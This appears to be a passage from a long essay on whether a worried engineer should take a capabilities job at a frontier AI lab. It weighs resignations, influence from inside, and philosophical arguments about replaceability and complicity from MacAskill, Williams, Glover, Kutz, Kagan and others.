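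Labs also have limits on what they will tolerate. OpenAI fired three safety researchers that fall for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this, and the Associated Press reported in October 2026 that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Curi attributes the researchers' power to scarcity, since labs need them and cannot easily find others like them. This makes it hard to defend a capability job by appealing to both replaceability and influence. An engineer whom the lab can replace within a month has little power to change its policy by threatening to leave. A researcher has that power only if leaving would hurt the lab, in which case others would not fully replace her capability work. She can still influence the lab without a threat, by noticing a fault or persuading a manager, but then she has to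 rely on the strength of her argument.

Gaining influence also tends to require doing the job well. One of the experts in favor of capability jobs advised spending at least 95% of working time on that, because criticism is far more powerful when it comes from a high performer. In a capability job, an employee who followed this advice would be speeding up the work she objects to.

### Resignations as public signals

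A resignation can influence people outside the lab. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's announcement, which had more than 100 million views within days, with two earlier ones. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million. All three gave similar warnings, so the difference in views must have come mostly from something other than the warnings.

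Lichtenberg suggests that growing opposition to data centers had prepared the public. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, likewise credits rising anxiety about AI and thinks Coxon had no idea what was coming. Paddo argues that the decisive difference was confirmation of the warning by colleagues such as Hubinger. All of these explanations came after the event. Someone considering a protest resignation should expect an audience closer to Sharma's than to Coxon's.

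Coxon's warning reached a large audience, but that is not evidence that it was true. No one has shown that any law or lab decision would have been different without the resignation. Senator Ted Cruz called the warning "scary as hell," but Senator Bernie Sanders had already been drafting a bill to pause AI development.

Coxon made his message more credible by giving something up. He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a rise in the company's value, though he kept his OpenAI shares. Employees who leave quietly send no such signal. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, which would have silenced some of the people with the most to say.

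If paddo is right about Hubinger's role, Coxon's resignation worked partly because others had stayed. A former employee's warning is easier to dismiss when no current employee confirms it, and current employees might not have spoken so plainly if Coxon had not resigned first.

### Staying or leaving

When the most worried people leave a lab, the balance of opinion among its staff can shift even if the lab fills every post. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers are very worried, and 100 of them resign. If the lab replaces all 100 but only 10 of the new hires are very worried, it now has 210 very worried researchers, and anyone who wants to slow down has fewer allies.

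OpenAI's history gives some support to this concern. After several senior members of its "superalignment" safety team resigned in the spring of 2024, the company dissolved the team. But two years later, OpenAI researchers were again challenging their executives, so new concerns or new people can revive dissent after such departures.

Staying at a lab also changes people. One expert in the survey had seen people at capability labs who already believed, or came to believe, that AI would be fairly easy to control, and suspected motivated reasoning and conformity. Another recommended keeping friends who worry about AI risk, and warned that people may change their views without hearing any argument they would once have accepted. High pay spread over several years also makes it harder for people to leave once they decide they should. A worried engineer who joins to influence the lab may therefore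 stop worrying before she has any influence.

People who want to slow capability work can use the earlier estimates to roughly compare leaving a lab with staying. At a replacement rate of 0.7, one ordinary researcher's departure delayed a lab by about 1.9 hours over two years, so 50 departures would delay it by about four days. To slow the lab more by staying, those 50 researchers would have to win a policy that delays it by more than four days on average, allowing for the chance that they fail.

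| What the 50 might win by staying | Delay if they succeed | Chance of success needed to match leaving |
|---|---|---|
| A two-week halt to all capability work | 14 days | About 29% |
| A six-week delay to one pretraining run | Two to three days | Leaving does more |
| A legal 60-to-90-day wait before using new models for research | About two months | About 7% |

The delays for the pretraining run and the legal wait are Lifland's estimates for Amodei's proposals. The table suggests that staying is most valuable for people with a realistic chance of winning a lasting rule, and has little value for people who can hope only for a short pause. It leaves out the public effect of 50 people resigning at once, which could be far larger than the effect of a four-day delay. It also leaves out that the same 50 people could campaign for the legal rule from outside.

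Seniority makes a large difference. One expert favored taking a very senior capability job to press for safety but opposed taking a junior one for that purpose. 80,000 Hours thinks the chance to change a lab's culture should be at most a bonus when deciding whether to join. Star researchers have the most influence inside a lab, and their departure would hurt it most, so a credible threat from them to leave may achieve more than staying quietly or resigning without warning.

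Our engineer has not joined yet, so she has less leverage than an employee. Few people will notice if she declines the offer, and she has no colleagues to persuade. Her refusal affects the lab mainly through the labor market, unless she tells the company why. If Amodei is right about how job candidates spread Anthropic's safety practices, several candidates giving the same reason may have some effect. She could also accept and try to gain influence, but by the time she is senior enough to use it, AI may have made researchers less scarce.

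## Whether being replaceable excuses taking part in harm

Suppose the engineer were certain that if she refused the job, the lab would immediately hire someone equally productive and careful, and AI would advance at the same speed. The evidence so far makes this very unlikely, but it is the best case for the permission claim, which is that she may take the job because her refusal would change nothing. Moral objections that hold even in this case do not depend on estimates of the replacement rate.

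### MacAskill's argument and the facts it needs

In the 2014 paper, MacAskill asks which career someone has most reason to choose for the sake of others, not what people are obliged to do. His answer is often a lucrative career whose earnings they give away. In his main example, Sophie could earn $50,000 a year as a doctor in a poor country, or $150,000 in another career and donate two thirds of it. As a doctor she would add little because, as with the surgeon, somebody else would have filled the post. Anyone who replaced her in the lucrative career would probably donate very little, so nearly all the good from her donations is extra.

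MacAskill then supposes that the best-paid job open to Sophie is at a petrochemical company whose emissions harm people. His argument for taking it runs roughly as follows:

1. If Sophie declines, the company will hire somebody else.
2. That person would cause at least as much pollution as she would.
3. So nobody is worse off because she takes the job.
4. Her donations make some people better off.
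5. If a choice makes some people better off and nobody worse off, the harm involved is no reason against it.
6. So the pollution gives her no reason to prefer a harmless job that pays much less.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are claims about facts, and the replacement rate bears directly on 1 and 2. Step 5 is the moral premise. MacAskill supports it by imagining that Sophie could ask the people climate change will hurt most. He argues that if they understood the situation, all of them would want her to take the job, because they might gain from it and could not lose.

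People who apply the argument to AI can easily overlook step 4. If the engineer keeps her salary and does exactly what the marginal hire would have done, her taking the job leaves nobody worse off but benefits nobody outside her household. The argument then removes one reason against taking the job but gives no altruistic reason to take it. An altruist in her position should work elsewhere if she could do even a little good there.

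Step 3 can also fail when her presence changes who suffers. MacAskill's example is a trader who speculates on wheat and makes food prices less stable for the poor. She would make different trades from her replacement and so hurt different people. He still defends her if the harm is a side effect that she foresees but does not intend, and he compares two cases:

- **She does less harm than her replacement would.** This is like diverting a runaway train from a track where it would kill five people to one where it will kill one.
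- **She does as much harm or more.** This is like bombing an arms factory to shorten a war, knowing that civilians nearby will die. The benefit must then be much larger than the harm. MacAskill doubts that it would be right to kill 100 civilians in this way to save 101 others.

The right comparison for the engineer depends on the harm she fears. If she fears a catastrophe that kills everyone, the pollution comparison fits, because the victims would be the same whoever trained the model. If she fears that criminals will misuse a particular feature she builds, her victims might be people whom the marginal hire's work would not have harmed.

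MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. He deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. MacAskill thinks that anyone who objects to working for a harmful organization has to explain why Schindler acted admirably. That is easy to explain, since he saved so many people. His example shows that a great good can justify working inside a terrible system, but not that working there is justified when it makes no difference.

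### Jobs that nobody may take

MacAskill does not extend his argument to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as hit man, concentration camp guard or child trafficker. Besides giving moral reasons, he argues on practical grounds that few decent people could bring themselves to do such work, and that doing it would discredit the cause they hoped to fund.

The Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog post *If you want to do the most good* objects that the practical reasons for earning to give don't separate a hit man from a banker. People who do terrible things often think of themselves as good, and the drug lord Pablo Escobar built houses and schools. If replaceability justifies taking a job, then any job is acceptable as long as someone equally able would otherwise take it.

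In a comment on the post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed that reprehensible jobs involve acts that are wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of people's rights. He suggested that replaceability can count only where a job causes harm indirectly, through a system with many participants. The post's author replied with a case of ten hit men who each give the same victim a dose of poison too small to kill on its own, though the ten doses together are fatal. Each man's contribution is partial and indirect, yet what he does is still reprehensible.

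Michael Cholbi, a philosopher who writes about the ethics of work, applies a similar test to particular jobs within a career. In *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, he writes that biological research is an acceptable career, but developing deadlier microbes for warfare is an unacceptable job. He has no precise criterion for which jobs are wrong in themselves, but he includes those that involve killing, cheating, violating rights or causing significant harm. He thinks people may follow their own interests in choosing among the remaining jobs, provided they do their fair share to improve the world.

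Cholbi also uses replaceability, but to release someone from doing a particular good. His biochemist, Gina, can either do laboratory research that she would enjoy or lobby for a drug that could prolong the lives of hundreds of premature babies a year. He thinks she may choose the research, partly because the drug company can find another good lobbyist. He never suggests that being replaceable would release her from the duty not to harm. The difference makes sense, because if a duty to help belongs to a whole group, anyone in the group can fulfill it, but nobody can fulfill another person's duty not to harm.

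Whether capability work is on Cholbi's list depends on how dangerous the work is and on whether exposing people to a risk they haven't accepted violates their rights. An engineer who accepts Evan Hubinger's estimate of a greater than 10% chance of extinction would find it hard to deny that the job belongs on the list.

### George, Jim and integrity

Bernard Williams devised the best-known case against the excuse in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a doctorate in chemistry but cannot find work. He is in poor health and has small children, and the family is under strain because his wife has to support them. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the colleague replies that the laboratory will still exist if he refuses, and that the job will go to a contemporary with no scruples,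 who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

Every consequence in the story favors taking the job, since George's family would be better off and the weapons would advance more slowly. Williams nevertheless thinks George would be right to refuse. He argues that a person's deepest commitments are more than another set of preferences to add to everyone else's. If George has to abandon his commitments whenever another chemist's plans change which choice has the best consequences, other people's projects determine what he does with his life. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity.

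MacAskill accepts this about George but thinks few people are in his position. Many young people have no deep commitment against such a job, and others have one that rests on a mistake. A campaigner who hates oil companies because she cares about the climate may not have noticed that she could do more for the climate by working at one and donating her pay. MacAskill cites Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist company but used the money to support Karl Marx.

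Engels could reconcile his job with his commitments because it advanced them. An engineer who opposes capability work because it brings danger closer can do the same only if taking the job reduces the danger. If the job changes nothing, it does not advance her commitment, and she is not making a mistake by refusing it. If she objects to being one of the people who build the technology, the number of other applicants is irrelevant.

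MacAskill supports step 5 with a second story from Williams. Jim, a traveler, arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty Indigenous captives. The captain tells Jim that, as a guest, he may shoot one captive and the other nineteen will go free. If Jim refuses, all twenty will die. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, but objected that utilitarians make the answer look too easy.

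Jim's case differs crucially from the engineer's because nineteen people survive as a result of what Jim does. If the captain were going to have all twenty shot regardless, and merely invited Jim to fire one of the shots, Jim would leave nobody worse off by accepting. Very few people would think that this made it all right. This altered story matches the "no difference" version of the replaceability argument much better, and it suggests that step 5 is appealing mostly because some people benefit in the original.

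### Glover's answer

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover argues that someone who refuses to take part in harm only to avoid doing wrong herself may be paying too much attention to herself. His main example is a scientist who admits that it would be better if nobody developed chemical weapons, but joins the work because somebody else would do it otherwise. Glover points out that a gas chamber guard at Bergen-Belsen could use the same excuse. Most of us would not take it seriously there, but he thinks it is very hard to refute if we judge actions by their consequences.

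In his Nobel lecture, Alexander Solzhenitsyn said that a brave person may see lies come into the world, and even rule it, but will not take part in them. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle and rejects it as a guide to action, for three reasons:

- Other people may pay for our clean hands. If Jim refuses to shoot in Williams's original story, nineteen captives pay with their lives.
- The principle assumes that doing harm is worse than deliberately letting the same harm happen, which Glover doubts.
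- It confuses judging people with judging actions. We can admire someone's honesty or horror of killing and still think that it led to the wrong decision.

He retells a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* about a wicked old woman in a lake of fire. An angel is pulling her out with an onion, the one thing she ever gave away. When other sinners grab hold of her, she kicks them off, shouting that the onion is hers, and it snaps.

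Glover's own reply to the scientist is that the excuse usually gets the facts wrong, because taking the job has other effects:

- **Alternatives.** The scientist could look for more useful research, which the next applicant may have no wish to do.
- **Influence.** Colleagues who respect the scientist may come to think better of weapons research. A refusal on principle does a little to make it less respectable, and an applicant who simply failed to get the job would have no such effect.
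- **Credibility.** Someone who refuses can campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite.
- **Character.** A scientist who plans to work as slowly as possible without getting fired has to lie every day, and may find it hard to confine the lying to the office.

These effects don't depend on how quickly the employer fills the post, so they count even at a replacement rate of 1. They also vary from person to person. Glover describes a scientist whom nobody listens to, with a large family, little money and almost no chance of other work. The side effects may favor taking the job for that scientist, and if they do, Glover thinks the excuse should stand. The engineer is in a much better position, because someone with an offer from a frontier lab usually has other good offers.

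Glover adds that people should sometimes not publicize the cases in which the excuse works, because most of us accept such reasoning too readily when it suits us.

### Taking part with others

Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) offers an objection to participation that does not depend on side effects. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, the philosopher Julia Nefsky reconstructs his account as saying that people act together when each intends to do a part in a shared project. If I fill a bucket with water so that we can build a sandcastle, I am building it with you, but not if I fill it to pour over your head. On this account, everyone who takes part is an "inclusive" author of what the group does and can truthfully say "we did it".

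Suppose two friends have a picnic. While one fetches drinks from the car, the other spreads the blanket over a bed of flowers and ruins the flowers. The friend who went for the drinks did nothing wrong and could not have prevented the damage. But Kutz thinks this friend still owes the gardener something, such as an apology or help with the cost, because the two were having the picnic together.

A frontier lab fits this description well. The engineer would know that she and a thousand colleagues were building a more capable model, and she would intend to do her part, whereas drivers who warm the climate have no common project. If the model did harm, she would be one of the people who did it, even though another engineer could have taken her place, just as another friend could have fetched the drinks.

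Nefsky accepts that participants may owe a response to the people they harm, but doubts that this makes taking part wrong. She tests the idea on a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A victim is attached to an electric shock machine with a thousand settings, and each of a thousand torturers turns the dial up by one. The victim can't feel the difference made by any single turn, but together the turns cause agony. Kutz can answer that the torturers, unlike the friends at the picnic, expect the harm and should therefore refuse to take part. Nefsky replies that each also knows that refusing will not reduce the pain. She thinks that unless refusing could play a significant part in preventing the harm, an appeal to participation doesn't explain why someone should refuse.

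Her criticism is strong on what refusing achieves, but it does not undermine the idea that the victim has a complaint against every torturer, including any who could have been replaced. A person wronged by a group can reasonably ask each member why they joined, and "you would have suffered just as much without me" is a weak answer.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. How much blame a contributor deserves depends, among other things, on how bad the main wrong is, how essential the contribution was, what the contributor knew and whether they shared the wrongdoers' purpose. They also think complicity can be the right choice overall. One of their cases is aid workers who helped Rwandan refugees in camps controlled by people who had carried out the genocide. The aid strengthened the killers, but without it many innocent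 people would have died.

This seems the most useful account for lab jobs, because it gives replaceability some weight without letting it settle the question. An engineer whom the lab can easily replace makes a less essential contribution than a star researcher, so she deserves less blame if things go badly. But her knowledge of the danger counts against her as much as if she were irreplaceable. The account also allows that a safety researcher may be justified in knowingly helping a reckless lab a little to protect the public a lot.

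### A small chance of a large harm

Many people who say "it makes no difference" mean that their own contribution is too small to matter, not that someone else would do exactly the same thing. Glover answers them with a story in which a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, and every bandit leaves with a clear conscience, but the villagers are just as hungry as after the first raid. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the noticeable harm to each villager, which adds up to a whole lunch.

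The philosopher Shelly Kagan defends a more general reply based on probability. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. If 67 people buy a chicken today, each can truthfully say that the butcher would have ordered two crates anyway. If exactly 75 do, each can truthfully say that without them the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer. A customer who has no idea how many others will come has a 1 in 25 chance of being in a group whose size is a multiple of 25, and 25 chickens then depend on that one purchase:

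1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

So buying one chicken leads, on average, to the raising of one more. The size of the crate cancels out. In general, suppose that *n* people's acts together do harm *H* and good *G*, and that one of the acts triggers the harm. Each person has a 1/*n* chance of causing the harm and does *G*/*n* of good for certain:

expected value of one act = *G*/*n* − *H*/*n*

This is negative whenever the acts together do more harm than good.

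The same reasoning shows how a few hours' delay could matter. Suppose that only the engineer's lab can build a certain dangerous model, and that without her the release would come 6.4 hours later, the earlier estimate for an ordinary researcher whom nobody replaces. Another team is working on a safeguard, which is equally likely to be ready at any hour of a two-year period that includes the release. The safeguard has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being ready in time only because of the delay. If having it in time would save a million lives, her absence would save about 365 lives on average, though she would almost certainly never learn whether it had saved anyone.

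If others would do 70% of her work in her absence, the figure falls to about 110 lives, and if they would do all of it, the figure falls to zero. Kagan's reply therefore answers the excuse that one person's part is too small, but not the excuse that someone else would do the same. Kagan accepts this. If a customer somehow knew that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day, a 67th purchase would harm no chickens, and his argument would not show that it was wrong.

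### Buffers and cases with no chance

Mark Budolfson thinks ordinary people often know enough to be in this exceptional position. His *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018) describes Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, a customer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering an extra 5,000 shirts, which averages one shirt per purchase. But anyone who knows Richard's sales history can see that one more purchase will almost certainly not trigger the larger print run.

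Suppose Richard's sales follow a bell curve centered on 15,000 and fall between 14,000 and 16,000 in about 95% of months. The chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt is then about 1 in 80 billion, so one more purchase adds an expected less than a ten-millionth of a shirt. If his sales were instead centered on 18,000, the chance would be about 1 in 1,250, and one more purchase would add an expected four shirts or so. The average effect per purchase is a poor guide in both cases, and it can understate a person's effect as badly as overstate it.

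Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain buffers like Richard's unsold shirts. Some American ranchers lease grazing land from the government and raise as many cattle as their permits allow, almost regardless of the price of beef. A lab with a fixed number of posts is in much the same position. If it has 500 posts and 700 candidates it would be happy to hire, the 200 extra candidates are a buffer, and one refusal will not leave a post empty. If there are only about 500 such candidates, almost every refusal will leave a post empty.

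The replacement-rate formula from labor economics averages over situations like these. An engineer who knows nothing about the lab's candidates should use the average, but one who knows how many good people the lab has just turned away should not. Even with a large buffer, the replacement rate for headcount may be close to 1 while each refusal slightly lowers the quality of the work, whether or not it crosses a threshold.

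*When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) replies to Budolfson that the best arguments that one person need not bother are equally arguments that a group need not bother, so the verdicts on the individual and the group don't really conflict. If the lab has 200 spare candidates, 50 people who refuse together will achieve as little as one. The conflict returns when more people refuse than the lab has spare candidates. If 250 candidates refuse, the lab will be 50 people short, even though each of the 250 could correctly say that one refusal would change nothing if the others accepted.

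Nefsky goes further than Budolfson and argues that in some cases one person has no chance of making a difference. Parfit's shock machine may be one of them. Kagan denies that such cases are possible. He imagines asking the victim "are you in pain?" at every setting. The answer is no at the start and yes at the end, so at least one turn of the dial must change it, and that turn makes a difference the victim can feel. His argument resembles the ancient puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap, and many philosophers doubt that the reasoning in that puzzle shows that adding one grain can create a heap.

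Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, thinks that even when an act has some chance of making a difference, the chance can be so tiny that for all practical purposes the act will not make one. By contrast, *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) holds that people misdescribe such cases. Either many contributions each do a very small amount of harm, or a few trigger a large amount, and the expected harm is much the same either way.

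This last reply is mostly convincing in the engineer's case. Her work makes the model arrive some hours earlier, whether or not anyone notices, and a 1 in 2,700 chance is large enough to take seriously when a million lives are at stake. People routinely wear seat belts to guard against smaller risks. The harder problem is estimating the chance, because nobody knows when the safeguard will be ready or whether anyone will use it.

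Kagan also warns against dividing a group's harm by its number of members. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four could have done it. The fifth person saves nobody by staying, but dividing would credit him with five lives and so justify his staying even if he could have saved someone else by leaving. Similarly, assigning the engineer a thousandth of everything her lab does would exaggerate what she could achieve by refusing.

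### Partial replacement and a more careful worker

When replacement is only partial, MacAskill's step 3 fails. In the earlier example, the engineer adds ten units of progress a year and the marginal hire would add seven. If the work is harmful, three units of harm happen only because she accepted, and replaceability can excuse at most the other seven. For a star researcher with a replacement rate of 0.12, it can excuse at most about an eighth of the contribution. The rest needs the same justification as any other harm.

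She is then like MacAskill's trader who does more harm than her replacement would. MacAskill holds that causing harm is worse than failing to do an equal amount of good, so on his view the benefit has to be much larger than the three extra units of harm.

The "better me" version of the argument replaces units of progress with units of danger. If each unit of the engineer's progress were 70% as dangerous as the marginal hire's, her ten units would be as dangerous as their seven. To do any good, she would have to make her work more than 30% safer per unit, which is plausible only in a job that leaves room for judgment.

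She could also copy Schindler and do the job badly. MacAskill presents this as admirable in Schindler's case, and in Williams's story George's lack of zeal makes accepting the job look better for the world. But Glover's warning about daily lying applies to her, and Schindler ran his factories, while she is an ordinary engineer. If she works slowly, she risks losing her job to the person she meant to keep out, and she can be openly cautious only as far as her managers will tolerate. Carlsmith's reason for joining Anthropic, that the work itself would do good, is sounder because it holds even if nobody else would take the job.

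### If everyone reasons this way

Suppose any one of five engineers could do a piece of work for a lab, and all five would prefer that nobody did it. If four of them would accept the work, the fifth is right that refusing makes no difference, and each of the others can say the same. If the other four would refuse, the fifth can stop the work by refusing too. "Somebody else would do it" is true in the first case only because the others would act on the same excuse.

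The obvious response to the scientist's excuse is to ask "what if everyone did that?" Glover reports the philosopher David Lyons's objection that the answer depends on how fully we describe the act. If every biologist worked on chemical weapons, the result would be terrible. But the excuse covers only people who would be replaced by someone equally good if they refused. If everyone in that situation accepted, no more weapons research would get done than if they had refused, so asking about everyone leads to the same conclusion as asking about the scientist alone.

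We could insist on the simpler description and ignore what other people will actually do, but Glover thinks this can make things much worse. A country that considered only what would happen if every country disarmed might disarm alone and be destroyed. Anthropic's case against pausing alone has the same structure. The disarmament example gives a lab a reason to consider its rivals' likely behavior, but it doesn't show that the lab has predicted that behavior correctly or may stop trying to change it.

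MacAskill admits that not everyone could follow his advice. If everybody went into philanthropy, there would be no charity workers or train drivers. His argument relies on most rich people keeping their money, and he hopes to change that. A commenter on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's post pointed out that when a good person takes a hit man's job, the hit man does not fill the good person's place at the charity. If many conscientious people take capability jobs to keep out careless people, safety groups and regulators will have fewer conscientious people to hire.

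There is also a question of fairness. Lyons compared voting with pushing a car up a hill. If six people are enough and eight offer to help, it seems unfair for one to stand back and enjoy the ride. Glover thinks the comparison fails, because the others have to push harder when one person stops, but a person who doesn't vote creates no extra work for other voters. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College lecture notes, replies that someone who cares about fairness thinks shirking is bad even when it burdens nobody else.

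The engineer's case is closer to the car case than to the voting case. If some candidates give up high pay because they want the lab to slow down, and she takes a post that one of them refused, she helps prevent their sacrifice from having that effect. They then have a complaint against her that is independent of any harm to the lab's eventual victims.

Glover's idea of a spiral suggests how refusals could matter even when each candidate is replaceable. Support for a small party can grow because it has already grown, and refusals may spread in the same way, since each one makes the next less lonely and more likely to matter. Candidates could speed this up with a conditional pledge. If a lab has 500 posts and 700 candidates it would be happy to hire, a pledge to refuse could take effect only once 201 of them had signed, so that nobody gave up a job for nothing. At that point the lab would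 be one good candidate short, and any signatory who broke the pledge would fill a post that would otherwise stay empty. The lab could still lower its standard, raise its pay or hire people who had never heard of the pledge, so organizers would need many more than 201 signatures to make much difference to its work.
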